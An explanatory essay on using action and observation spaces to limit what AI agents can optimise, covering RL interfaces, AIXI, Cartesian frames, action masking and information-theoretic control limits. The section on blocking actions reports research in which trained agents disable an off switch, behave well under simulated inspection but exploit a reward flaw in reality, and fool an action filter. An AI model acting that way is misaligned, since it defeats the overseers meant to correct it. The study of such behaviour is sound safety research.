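# Action and observation spaces as a means of limiting what AI agents can optimise

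## What are an agent's actions and observations, and who decides?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information and chooses what to do next in pursuit of some goal. Formal models describe an agent by its action space, the set of outputs it can choose among, and its observation space, the set of inputs it can receive. A chess program chooses among legal moves and receives board positions, while a chatbot produces and receives text. Designers specify both sets before the agent runs, and several proposals for safer AI use them as a limit. The reasoning is that an agent with no action for sending messages cannot plan around sending them. The hardest case is the agent's own computation. If a designer leaves it out of the action space, whether the agent can still alter its own workings depends on what the two sets describe, which is less obvious than the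 formal definitions make it look.

### The interface, and one turn of the loop

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an interface as a pair (*A*, *O*) of countable sets, with at least two actions in *A* and at least one observation in *O*. An agent needs at least two actions to have a choice, but it can still choose if its observation is always the same. A history is a finite sequence of actions and observations, *a*₀*o*₁*a*₁*o*₂ and so on. An environment is a function that takes a history and a new action and returns a probability for each possible observation. A policy takes a history and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The paper makes no real distinction between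 an agent and its policy.

A heating controller for one room might have an action space with two members, heater on and heater off, and an observation space of eleven whole-degree thermometer readings, from 15 to 25. Each step lasts ten minutes, and its reward is minus the distance between the reading and 20. If the last reading was 18 and the policy outputs "on" for the history so far, the next reading might be 19, depending on the heater, the weather and whether anyone opens a window. The reward is then −1, the pair (on, 19) is added to the history, and the cycle repeats. Each step has 2 × 11 = 22 possible pairs, so a policy has to supply an action for each of 484 histories of two steps and 10,648 of three.

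The same scheme covers much richer systems. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a dialogue. If message length is capped, the set of possible text messages is finite, and that set serves as both *A* and *O*. In the paper's account, the designer knows both sets exactly and is uncertain only about the probability with which the environment returns each observation.

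### What it means to optimise

Optimising here means selecting the policy that scores best among those the interface allows. The score might be the average reward per step, or a discounted sum in which a reward *k* steps away is weighted by γ^*k*, with γ below 1. Abel and colleagues describe this as the problem of an agent designer, who seeks arg max *v*(λ, *e*) over a set Λ of available agents, where *v* is the score and *e* the environment.

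A designer can leave the choice of policy to a training process, which adjusts the numbers inside a program until its policy scores well. The resulting heating controller may do no searching of its own and may simply switch on below 20. A planner instead calculates at every step which readings are likely to follow "on" and "off", what the best reply to each reading would be, and so on up to some horizon. It then takes the action with the highest expected total. Training and planning both search among functions from histories to members of *A*, so neither can return a policy that outputs "open the window", which is not in *A*.

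The extreme case of a planner is AIXI, an idealised agent due to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI starts without knowing which environment it faces. It works with a weighted mixture of all environments that a program could compute (strictly, all whose probabilities a program can approximate from below), and shorter programs get more weight. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the mixture as

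ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₜ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₜ) = Σ *w*ᵢ νᵢ(*e*₁…*e*ₜ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₜ),

where each *e* is an observation together with a reward, each νᵢ is one candidate environment and *w*ᵢ is its weight. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward under ξ, on the assumption that it will also choose best at every later step.

AIXI is not part of the environment it plans about. Wyeth and Hutter call it a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because its actions adapt to what it receives but nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. They report a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts AIXI with an agent that is part of its environment, and points out that AIXI is uncomputable while the environments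 it considers are computable, so the agent is made of "a different sort of stuff" from its world. This separation causes a technical problem even without self-modification. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing a second AIXI falls outside the class of environments that the first one considers, so proofs that rely on the true environment belonging to that class no longer apply. The same paper describes clean separation of agent and environment as the typical assumption in single-agent reinforcement learning, so AIXI draws this line where much less powerful agents usually do.

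### Who draws the line

The modeller decides what counts as an agent's actions and observations. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives the usual rule that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore part of the environment, even though they are inside the robot. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge, since an agent may have a complete description of its environment and still find the task hard, as with a Rubik's cube.

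The chapter also places the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside the same body, because the reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This requirement is a stipulation about the model and does not make a real reward circuit hard to reach.

The line between agent and environment can usually be drawn in several defensible places. In the chapter's driving example, the driver's actions might be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques on the tyres, or choices of destination. The chapter also describes a bioreactor whose learning agent outputs target temperatures and stirring rates, while lower-level controllers run the heating elements and motors. The room heater's actions could be on and off, or they could be target temperatures for a simpler thermostat, which would then be part of the environment.

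The mathematics does not mark either side as the real agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that swapping *A* and *O* turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the division separately for each agent and counts other agents as part of that agent's environment. If the next room has its own heating controller, for example, a modeller can treat that second controller as part of the first one's environment. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) proves that, while the other agents' policies stay fixed, averaging over their actions preserves the focal agent's possible trajectories, their probabilities and its expected return. If the second controller learns from one episode to the next, the first one's environment changes over time, even though the rules of the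 joint system stay the same.

### What depends on the line and what does not

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) examines what happens to value functions when the boundary between agent and environment moves but the program stays the same. Programs that learn arcade games from the screen often shrink the image before a neural network processes it. One can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the agent receives small images, or as part of the agent, so that it receives large ones. The code is the same either way, but the optimal value function *Q*\* generally differs. *Q*\* gives the expected discounted reward for taking a given action in a given state and making the best possible choices afterwards. Two large images that shrink to the same small one can have different values, and only the second description distinguishes them.

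Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner has a single candidate function, which predicts 0.5 in both. This prediction is wrong each time if the situations are described separately, because the true values are 1 and 0, but it is exactly right if they are described as one situation with a random reward, because the true value is then 0.5. The learner's data and calculations are the same under both descriptions, and it cannot choose badly because it has only one action. Yet the standard performance guarantee is a return of at least 0.5 under the one-situation description and only −0.5 under the other.

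Many learning algorithms work the same wherever the boundary between agent and environment is drawn, provided that the designer has fixed the function approximator (the adjustable function, often a neural network, that estimates values). These algorithms use states only through the function's outputs, which do not depend on the boundary. The expected return of a fixed policy does not depend on it either, since one can estimate that return by running the policy and adding up the rewards. The optimal return does depend on the boundary, because one that lets in more information allows better policies.

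The exceptions include Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many continuations from the current situation and so has to restore that situation repeatedly. A programmer can restore it by copying the computer's memory, or by replaying the same actions and observations from the start. The memory copy can include the state of the pseudorandom number generator, in which case every "random" event comes out the same way each time and the planner in effect knows the outcomes in advance. Jiang shows that demonstrations from an optimal expert with this privileged information can be useless to a learner that receives only the screen. Behaviour changes here because the two boundaries correspond to different operations on the computer.

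*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends the point from value functions to agency itself. The paper starts from four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour in light of that goal. It argues that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer makes, and it calls these choices together a reference frame. For example, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description "has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees", so an observer needs some principle to tell meaningful goals from empty ones. Whether a system adapts also depends on the observer, who could call a fixed rule from inputs to outputs adaptive because its output varies or static because the rule itself never changes.

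The paper presents its argument as purely philosophical and does not yet offer a formal definition of a frame or a proof. The part about boundaries is the best supported, because Jiang's results support it. The part about adaptation matters more for self-modification. A policy in the formal sense covers every possible history, so a program that learns is one unchanging policy whose outputs vary as the history grows. Abel and colleagues had already proved in 2023 that any agent can be redescribed, in infinitely many ways, as switching among simpler policies. Saying that an agent "changed its policy" therefore requires picking some simpler policy as the thing that changed, such as the one given by the program's current stored numbers.

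The temperature of the room does not depend on where we draw the line between agent and environment. Suppose the heating controller smooths its readings over an hour. The relay clicks at the same times whether we call the smoothing part of the agent or part of the room. The same goes for the stored numbers that determine the controller's behaviour. If some sequence of outputs can change those numbers, it can still do so after we label the memory "internal", whereas a lock that prevents writing to the memory might stop it. Treating what a machine does to itself as part of what it does is a small extension of Jiang's paper, which is about performance guarantees and never mentions safety. A change of label can still matter indirectly, when it leads an engineer to build something different.

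### Stated, implemented and physical

An agent's interface on paper can differ from that of the physical machine, so it helps to distinguish three levels. The stated interface is the set of actions and observations listed in the formal model. For the heating controller, these are two actions and eleven readings. Proofs about the controller apply to this level.

The implemented interface is what the software actually passes in and out. Suppose the program switches the heater by sending a networked relay one byte, which can take 256 values. The relay treats 1 as on and 0 as off. It also treats 7 as an instruction to accept new settings. If a check between the policy and the network lets only 0 and 1 through, the implemented actions match the stated ones. If the policy writes the byte directly, it has 256 actions, even if the design document lists only two.

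Inputs have the same gap. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) separates the signals that an environment emits from those that reach the agent, and calls the fixed mapping between them the transduction function. One example is a robot whose camera produces larger images than the robot can handle. In some of the paper's experiments, the mapping crops a view of 24 × 24 pixels to as little as the central 4 × 4. In the heating system, the sensor's packet might carry the time and the battery level along with the temperature. The time and battery level count as observations unless the code strips them out before the policy runs.

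The same interface can also have very different implementations. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) generates practice environments in which software agents read email and call online services. From the agent's side, the range of possible situations is effectively infinite, but the implementation is a few mock databases in memory, initially filled from a file. Sending an email there need only change a database entry, while the same action connected to a real mail server reaches a person.

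The third level is physical effects, which include everything the running machine does to the world, listed or not. The relay clicks, the heater draws current, and the processor gives off heat. If the thermometer sits in the same case as the processor, a long calculation raises the next reading. The controller's internal computation then affects its own observations through a path that neither *A* nor *O* includes. Moving the thermometer would close this path, but checking outgoing bytes would not.

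Engineers can compare the stated and implemented levels by reading and testing code, but only if the code contains the limit. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) warns that software conventions in which an agent's authority appears only implicitly in its prompt, the text that instructs a language model, will be hard to replace once other systems depend on them. Telling a model in its prompt to email only colleagues narrows the stated action space. But if the mail program accepts any address, the implemented action space is unchanged, and the instruction can at most make some actions less likely.

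## Which outcomes can an agent bring about with a given set of actions?

Even when software restricts an agent to the actions on the designer's list, the list does not show what the agent can achieve with them. Opening a valve has different results in hot and cold weather, and opening it thirty times may do something that opening it once cannot. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the theory of Cartesian frames, which describes an agent's options by the outcomes they can guarantee.

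### Control and observation in a Cartesian frame

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines a frame over a set *W* of possible worlds as a triple (*A*, *E*, ·), where *A* is the set of the agent's options, *E* is the set of possible environment states, and the dot is a function that takes one of each and returns a world. A small frame can be written as a table with a row for each option, a column for each environment state and a world in each cell. A later presentation for philosophers, also titled *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), calls the options acts. An act can be a complete policy, such as "open the valve only if it is hot", so *A* is closer to a set of available policies than to the action space of a reinforcement learner.

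A property of the world corresponds to the set *S* of worlds that have it. Garrabrant's definitions are:

- The agent can ensure *S* if some act leads to a world in *S* whatever the environment does (∃*a* ∈ *A*, ∀*e* ∈ *E*: *a*·*e* ∈ *S*).
- It can prevent *S* if some act leads to a world outside *S* whatever the environment does.
- It can control *S* if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- It can observe *S* if, for every pair of acts *a*₀ and *a*₁, the set *A* contains an act that has the same result as *a*₀ whenever the resulting world is in *S*, and the same result as *a*₁ whenever it is not.

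Suppose an agent can open or close a valve, and the weather can be hot or cold. Garrabrant's example has the same structure, but with an umbrella instead of a valve and rain instead of heat.

| Act | Hot | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Open | open, hot | open, cold |
| Close | closed, hot | closed, cold |
| Open only if hot | open, hot | closed, cold |
| Open only if cold | closed, hot | open, cold |

The first agent has only the actions "open" and "close". It controls whether the valve is open or closed, because one row lies wholly inside the set {open-hot, open-cold} and the other lies wholly outside it. It controls nothing else. It can ensure any set of three worlds, since each contains a full row, but it cannot prevent one, since each also overlaps the other row. The agent cannot observe the temperature, because it has no action that opens the valve when it is hot and closes it when it is cold.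 It can observe only trivial properties, which hold in every world or in none.

Adding the two conditional acts gives the agent four acts, one for every combination of a choice for hot weather and a choice for cold weather, so it can observe the temperature. It still cannot control the temperature, because every row has one hot cell and one cold cell. But observing the temperature lets it control how the valve relates to the weather. It now controls four properties instead of two, and the new ones are "the valve is open exactly when it is hot" and "the valve is open exactly when it is cold".

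No property can be both controllable and observable if *E* has at least one member. Garrabrant derives this from a lemma: if *S* is observable, every column of the table lies wholly inside *S* or wholly outside it. Suppose some column were mixed, with *a*₀ leading to an outcome in *S* and *a*₁ to one outside it. Observability would guarantee an act that copies *a*₁ when its own outcome is in *S* and copies *a*₀ when it is not. If that act's outcome in this column were in *S*, it would equal the outcome of *a*₁, which is outside *S*. If it were outside *S*, it would equal the outcome of *a*₀, which is in *S*. Both cases are contradictory, so no column can be mixed. But control of *S* requires one row inside *S* and another outside it, which makes every column mixed. To observe the position of the valve in this sense, the agent would need an act that closes the valve if it is open and opens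 it if it is closed.

The room heater from the previous section is not a counterexample, because it observes and controls the temperature at different times. At noon it responds to the noon reading, which it can no longer change, and influences the 12:10 reading, which it has not yet received. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* treats this as a hint of an arrow of time, with observable facts coming before controllable ones, although a frame does not represent time explicitly.

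This definition of control is very strict. Garrabrant adds a third environment state to the umbrella example, a meteor that strikes before the agent is born. Every act leads to the same world in that state, so the agent no longer controls anything, though it can still ensure "I have an umbrella or a meteor struck". The meteor is a remote possibility and hardly reduces the agent's practical influence, so a lack of controllable properties is poor evidence that an agent is harmless. Garrabrant and his co-authors leave adding probabilities to future work. The next section covers measures of control in bits, which can capture partial influence.

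### Taking an act away

Garrabrant and colleagues call removing acts "committing". It reduces *A* to a subset *B* and leaves the environment and the function unchanged. Any act in *B* that ensures a property was already available in *A*, so removing acts never adds a property that the agent can ensure, prevent or control. For example, removing the two conditional acts takes the valve agent from four controllable properties back to two.

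Predicting which properties the agent will no longer control is harder. Suppose a designer worries about a closed valve in a heatwave and removes "close" from the four acts. The agent no longer controls whether the valve is open, because no remaining act keeps it closed in both hot and cold weather. But "open only if cold" still leaves the valve closed in a heatwave, so the outcome the designer feared remains possible. The agent also still controls whether the valve's position matches the weather.

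Control can also come from a combination of acts. An agent whose only act is to open a valve does not control the valve, because it cannot prevent the valve from being open. The same goes for an agent whose only act is to close it, but an agent with both acts does control the valve. Reviewers who approve acts one at a time can miss this.

Removing actions does not reduce what the agent can observe as steadily. Once "close" is removed, the temperature is no longer observable by the formal definition, because no remaining act involves closing in both the heat and the cold. Two of the three remaining acts still depend on the weather, however. If the designer removes every act except "open", every property becomes observable, because any conditional choice between "open" and "open" is "open". This does not mean that the agent has gained a sensor. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* accepts this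 odd result as a consequence of defining inputs by what the agent can condition its choices on.

What an agent can ensure or prevent depends as much on the list of environment states as on the list of acts. Removing states from *E* can only add to the agent's control. For example, the umbrella agent regains its control once the meteor is ruled out. A designer who concludes that an agent cannot control something is therefore relying on the environment being as unpredictable as it is in the model.

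### Harmless actions in sequence

Suppose the valve is above an empty tank, and the agent chooses "open" or "close" once a minute. Each minute with the valve open adds one centimetre of water, and the thirtieth centimetre makes the tank overflow. Neither action can cause a flood in a single minute. Over thirty minutes, however, the agent can choose among 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) sequences of actions. It controls whether the tank overflows, because choosing "open" every time causes a flood and choosing "close" every time prevents one. A check of each action on its own would correctly find both safe, but it would miss the flood that a sequence of them can cause.

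Actions can also combine when one supplies information that another uses. Reading a confidential file reveals nothing to outsiders, and emailing an outsider leaks nothing if the sender knows no secrets. But an agent that has read the file can then leak its contents by email.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes a form of regulation to address this problem. Developers can leave obviously dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, out of the action space, but they cannot vouch for the combined effect of thousands or millions of optimised actions. Much work on safe reinforcement learning marks some environment states as unsafe. This requires someone to define and observe those states, which Osogami considers impractical in an open-ended world. The agent's own actions are easier to record.

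In its simplest form, the proposal would let an agent take *T* actions in a row without human involvement once there is enough evidence that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions carries very low existential risk. The evidence would have to hold for any starting state that normally occurs in the agent's absence. Developers would describe the action space to a regulator, state the limit on the length of autonomous sequences, and submit the safety evidence for shorter ones. If several agents work together, the limit would apply to the graph of their joint actions.

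The step from *T* − 1 to *T* looks like the weakest part, because it assumes that a slightly longer sequence is only slightly riskier. That assumption fails wherever harm has a threshold. In the tank example, every sequence of 29 actions leaves the water below the brim, so the rule permits 30, and the thirtieth opening causes the flood. The evidence would also be limited in practice, since two possible actions at each of 29 steps make about 537 million sequences. It also would not cover a second run that starts with water left over from the first, because the tank is never half full in the agent's absence.

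The limit also depends on what counts as one action. Osogami suggests counting steps with tangible effects, such as calls to outside software, and perhaps not counting each generated word or update to the agent's internal state. Developers would define both the action space and the measure of length, so they could package a thousand commands as one script and count it as one action. Osogami lists as open questions which actions to count and how to make agents halt reliably at the limit. The proposal does not cover agents whose actions combine by chance, and it relies on legal penalties against developers who exploit loopholes.

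Limiting an agent to sequences of at most *T* actions reduces what it can achieve, for the same reason that removing actions does. How much danger the limit removes depends on how much the agent can do in *T* actions, which can't be determined from *T* alone.

### Removing an action before training and blocking it afterwards

A designer can remove an action before training, or let the agent train with it and block it later. Action masking is a standard reinforcement learning technique for removing actions in particular situations. A neural network gives every action a score, the mask sets any forbidden action's score to minus infinity, and the network then converts the scores into probabilities. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three actions with equal scores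 each have probability 1/3. Masking one of them reduces its probability to zero and raises the other two to 1/2.

An agent that trains under a mask never tries the forbidden action, so it does not learn to avoid it. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that such policies fail when the mask is removed, because training did not require the network to learn when an action is valid. A designer who removes an action this way has to keep the mask in place for as long as the agent runs.

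Blocking an action after training doesn't change the agent's policy, so the agent still selects that action and may have taken earlier steps that are only useful if it succeeds. If the action is blocked during training, the agent may learn to get around the block. Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether it does depends on the learning algorithm.

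The function *P*_A(*a* | π, *s*) can represent an override of an agent's actions. It gives the probability that action *a* is executed in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. Because the function takes the whole policy as input, it can represent a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in other states before letting it proceed. An agent can evade such a supervisor by steering towards states with less oversight, for instance by disabling an off switch, or by adopting a policy that does not trigger the override, for instance one that looks harmless under inspection.

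Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates the value of an action from the equation

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all next actions *a*′. The override does not appear in the equation. The maximum includes actions that the supervisor would block, and the learner updates its estimate for the action that was really executed. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without any override, provided that every action is executed in every state infinitely often. A block that never lets an action through breaks that condition, so the proof does not cover it.

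Sarsa, a related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of one next action. In the version Langlois and Everitt call virtual Sarsa, this action is drawn from the agent's own policy, and the learner again ignores overrides. Their empirical Sarsa uses the next action actually executed, so it learns to avoid states where overrides will reduce its reward, although it still ignores the override of its current action. Evolution strategies test whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, so they can discover either kind of evasion.

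In one experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real one abort, which gives a reward of −3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column of the table is calculated from these rewards.

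| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and completed the task without exploiting the flaw would average 1.8. Evolution strategies found a higher-scoring policy that behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until its overseers pose less of a threat to it. They suggest that the low-scoring Q-learning agent may be preferable because it keeps getting caught, which makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

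Ignoring overrides is not always desirable. In one small grid world, a supervisor may interrupt the agent unless the agent disables its off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies disabled the switch but avoided the whisky.

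A designer could get the right behaviour in both worlds by changing what the learner records. If, in the whisky world, it records the move it chose instead of the random move that replaced it, the drunkenness becomes part of the environment and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. This moves the agent–environment boundary, and behaviour changes because the learner receives different data.

An agent can adapt to an override without foreseeing it. Langlois and Everitt's diagram has an arrow from the override to the policy, which might suggest that foresight is needed, and *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model so that each decision depends only on the current state. The adaptation happens during training, which favours policies that do better under the override.

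The environments are tiny, and the four algorithms do not include policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models. But Langlois and Everitt also cite a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained filter on its actions. An override during training therefore limits an agent less than leaving the action out, because the agent may be rewarded for getting past the override.

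### What a narrower action space costs

Removing actions can never improve the best possible policy, because every policy that remains was available before, but it can improve the policy that training finds, because there are fewer policies to search. Whether removing actions worsens the agent's performance depends mostly on whether those actions were useful.

Zabounidis and colleagues studied actions that are useless in most situations, using Craftax, a survival and crafting game, and MiniHack, a collection of dungeon tasks. In their main illustration, an agent walks down a corridor to a staircase, and "descend" does nothing until the last square. Without a mask, training lowers the probability of "descend" at every corridor square. The network uses the same parameters for all squares, so the probability also falls at the staircase before the agent has ever reached it.

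Zabounidis and colleagues prove that the probability of the agent trying to descend at the staircase is at most e^(−*K*)/*n*, for a simplified policy whose network represents the corridor and the staircase in similar ways. Here *n* is the number of actions and *K* is the suppression accumulated so far. With ten actions and *K* = 5, the agent would try to descend less than once in a thousand visits. A mask avoids this problem, and they cite earlier work in which masking outperformed penalties for invalid actions by more than 50%.

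Exact masks require information about which actions are valid at every step, and many real settings don't provide it. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained a network with exact masks and also trained it to predict them. Using its predicted masks, the agent scored 43.2, about 2% below the 43.9 it scored with exact masks. According to them, mistakes about common actions such as walking matter little, but mistakes about rare and necessary actions such as descending reintroduce the original problem.

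The 2% loss comes from predicting the mask. Removing the masked actions loses nothing in itself, because the theory assumes that some valid action is always strictly better than any invalid one. But an action removed for safety may be the best one for the task. An office assistant that cannot send email will fail at some of its work however well it is trained, and a result about useless actions can't be used to estimate how much.

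Stappert and colleagues come closer to this case, because their masks also exclude valid actions that human experts would advise against. One type of mask allows only actions within a distance *M* of the action an expert rule suggests. Masks of this general kind led to considerably better policies for scheduling cars through a paint shop, where the aim is to change colour as rarely as possible. Without a mask, the policy never learned to manage peak electricity load, a task in which the agent can switch equipment off only a limited number of times.

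They also found that enforcing a rule that is not optimal can lower performance. One of their examples is a rule against ordering more than twice the previous period's demand. A shop that sold 40 units last week could order at most 80, even if a customer had already reserved 120 for the coming week. More training would not help, because ordering 120 is no longer among the agent's actions.

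## What do observations add to what an agent can optimise?

Designers can also limit an agent by withholding observations. An observation affects the world only by letting the agent fit its actions to the circumstances. How much this adds to what the agent can optimise depends on what we count, and different measures in bits can differ by a factor of thousands.

### How many policies an observation adds

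Suppose an agent receives one observation and then takes one action. A deterministic policy assigns an action to each possible observation, so there are |*A*|^|*O*| such policies. Two actions and two observations give four policies, which are the four acts of the valve agent in the previous section. Without the observation, the agent has only two policies, "open" and "close".

The room heater has two actions and eleven readings, which gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 policies for a single step, compared with two for a controller without a thermometer. A twelfth reading would double the number to 4,096, while adding a third heater setting instead would raise it to 3¹¹ = 177,147. Longer runs widen the gap between having a thermometer and not having one, because the second action can depend on both readings so far. Over two steps, the controller chooses an action for each of 11 first readings and each of 121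 pairs of readings, which gives 2¹³² policies, or about 5 × 10³⁹, compared with four without a thermometer.

An extra observation cannot lower the best achievable score as long as the environment behaves the same whether or not the agent looks, because the agent can always ignore it. The observation raises that score only if it carries information relevant to the result, so the number of policies it adds is a poor guide to the improvement. For example, showing the heating controller a coin toss along with each reading would square the number of one-step policies, to about 4.2 million, but the best of them would keep the room no closer to 20 degrees than before.

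### One bit observed, at most one extra bit removed

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*). A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and the location of an object equally likely to be in any of eight places has three. The mutual information I(*X*; *C*) is the average drop in uncertainty about *X* from learning *C*.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), used these quantities to limit what a controller can gain by looking. Let *X* be the state of a system before the controller acts, *X*′ the state afterwards, and *C* the action it picks. Then

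H(*X*) − H(*X*′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(*X*; *C*),

where ΔH_open is the largest reduction in entropy that a controller can achieve without any information about the state. Each bit of information about the system can therefore remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

Their simplest example is a system with two equally likely states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either keep the state or flip it. A controller that can't observe the state removes no uncertainty, because a random bit is still random after a flip. A controller that can observe it keeps 0 and flips 1, so the result is always 0. This controller observes one bit and removes one bit of uncertainty, which is the most the theorem allows.

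In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd gave the same controller an unreliable sensor. When the sensor was wrong 10% of the time, the system ended in state 1 in 10% of cases, which left 0.47 bits of entropy. The sensor supplied 0.53 bits of information, and the controller removed the same amount of entropy.

The theorem also applies to coarse sensors. Suppose an object lies somewhere on a rail 64 centimetres long, and the controller can slide it any distance but sees only which of eight equal stretches it is in. This observation gives the controller three bits of information. The controller can slide every stretch onto the same target stretch, so it can confine the object to 8 centimetres of the rail but can't place it more precisely than that. A designer can therefore make an agent's control less precise by making its sensor coarser,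 provided the agent can't get the same information from another source.

The proof treats a sighted controller as a collection of blind ones. When the controller picks an action *c*, it acts like a blind controller that always picks *c*, but on a narrower range of starting states. The entropy after that action is therefore at least H(*X* | *c*) − ΔH_open. Averaging over actions gives H(*X*′ | *C*) ≥ H(*X* | *C*) − ΔH_open. The bound follows because H(*X*′) is at least H(*X*′ | *C*), and H(*X*) − H(*X* | *C*) is the mutual information between *X* and *C*.

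This argument requires ΔH_open to be the best blind result over every possible starting distribution, not only the one the controller faces. For example, a dial has positions 0 to 31. If the agent enters the dial's current position, the dial moves to 0. Otherwise, it moves to a random position from 1 to 31. The dial starts at 7 or 12 with equal probability, which is one bit of entropy. An agent that sees the dial can always bring it to 0, leaving no entropy. A blind agent can do no better than enter 7 or 12, which is right half the time and leaves about 3.5 bits of entropy, so observing one bit makes a difference of about 3.5 bits.

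The theorem still holds because its baseline is higher. If the dial always started at 7, a blind agent could enter 7 and leave no entropy, so ΔH_open is 0, not −2.5. The sighted agent's one-bit reduction is then exactly at the limit. The theorem limits how much entropy an agent removes, but it can badly understate what the agent would lose if a designer took away its sensor.

A blind controller can also be very effective. If the controller of the two-state system had a third action that set the state to 0 regardless of its previous value, it could remove the whole bit of uncertainty without observing the state, so taking away its sensor would not limit it.

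In other systems, every available action adds entropy. Touchette and Lloyd discuss chaotic systems, in which small differences between starting states grow at each step. If uncertainty about the state doubles at each step even under the best action chosen without observation, a controller needs at least one bit of information per step to keep the system where it is. In *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit for controllers that maintain a steady state in a noisy system. The controller needs information at least as fast as the system's entropy would grow without control, so an agent that must keep correcting for noise depends heavily on its observations. The paper applies this limit to problems ranging from the control of a random bit to the navigation of microbes.

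However, entropy does not indicate which outcome occurs. A tank that always floods and a tank that never floods both have zero entropy. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control and accept that control involves more.

### Fifty bits that unlock a million

The same rate of exchange does not hold for an agent's power to choose between outcomes. Observing 50 more bits can let it determine more than 50 more bits of the result, for example when those bits are a password.

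Suppose an agent can send a message of a million bits, but a random 50-bit password protects the channel. In a single action, the agent submits a guess at the password and a message. If the guess is right, the output is the message; otherwise, the output is all zeros. We can measure the agent's power by how many bits an onlooker could learn about its intended message from the output. An agent that has not seen the password guesses it with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so its power is about a billionth of a bit. An agent that has seen the password controls all million bits.

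Partial knowledge of the password gives an agent little control until that knowledge is nearly complete. An agent that knows 30 of the 50 bits guesses the rest correctly about once in a million attempts, so it controls about one bit on average. With 40 bits known it controls about 1,000, and with 49 about half a million. Over this range, each further bit of the password doubles the average number of bits the agent controls.

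The password example is consistent with the Touchette–Lloyd theorem because the theorem concerns entropy reduction, which measures how much more predictable the result becomes, while the example measures how many results the agent can choose among. Suppose the state of the system consists of the password and the output. At the start, the password is unknown and the output is all zeros, so the entropy is 50 bits. An agent that knows the password and sends one particular message changes the output from one known value to another. The password is still random to everyone else, so the entropy is still 50 bits, even though the agent has selected one output from 2^1,000,000 possibilities.

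The million bits are the capacity of a channel that someone had already connected to the agent's actions, and the password only opens that channel. To find out what an observation could add, a designer therefore has to look at what the agent could do with it through the available actions, because counting the bits in a log file would not show that 50 of them are an administrator's password.

### From entropy to goals

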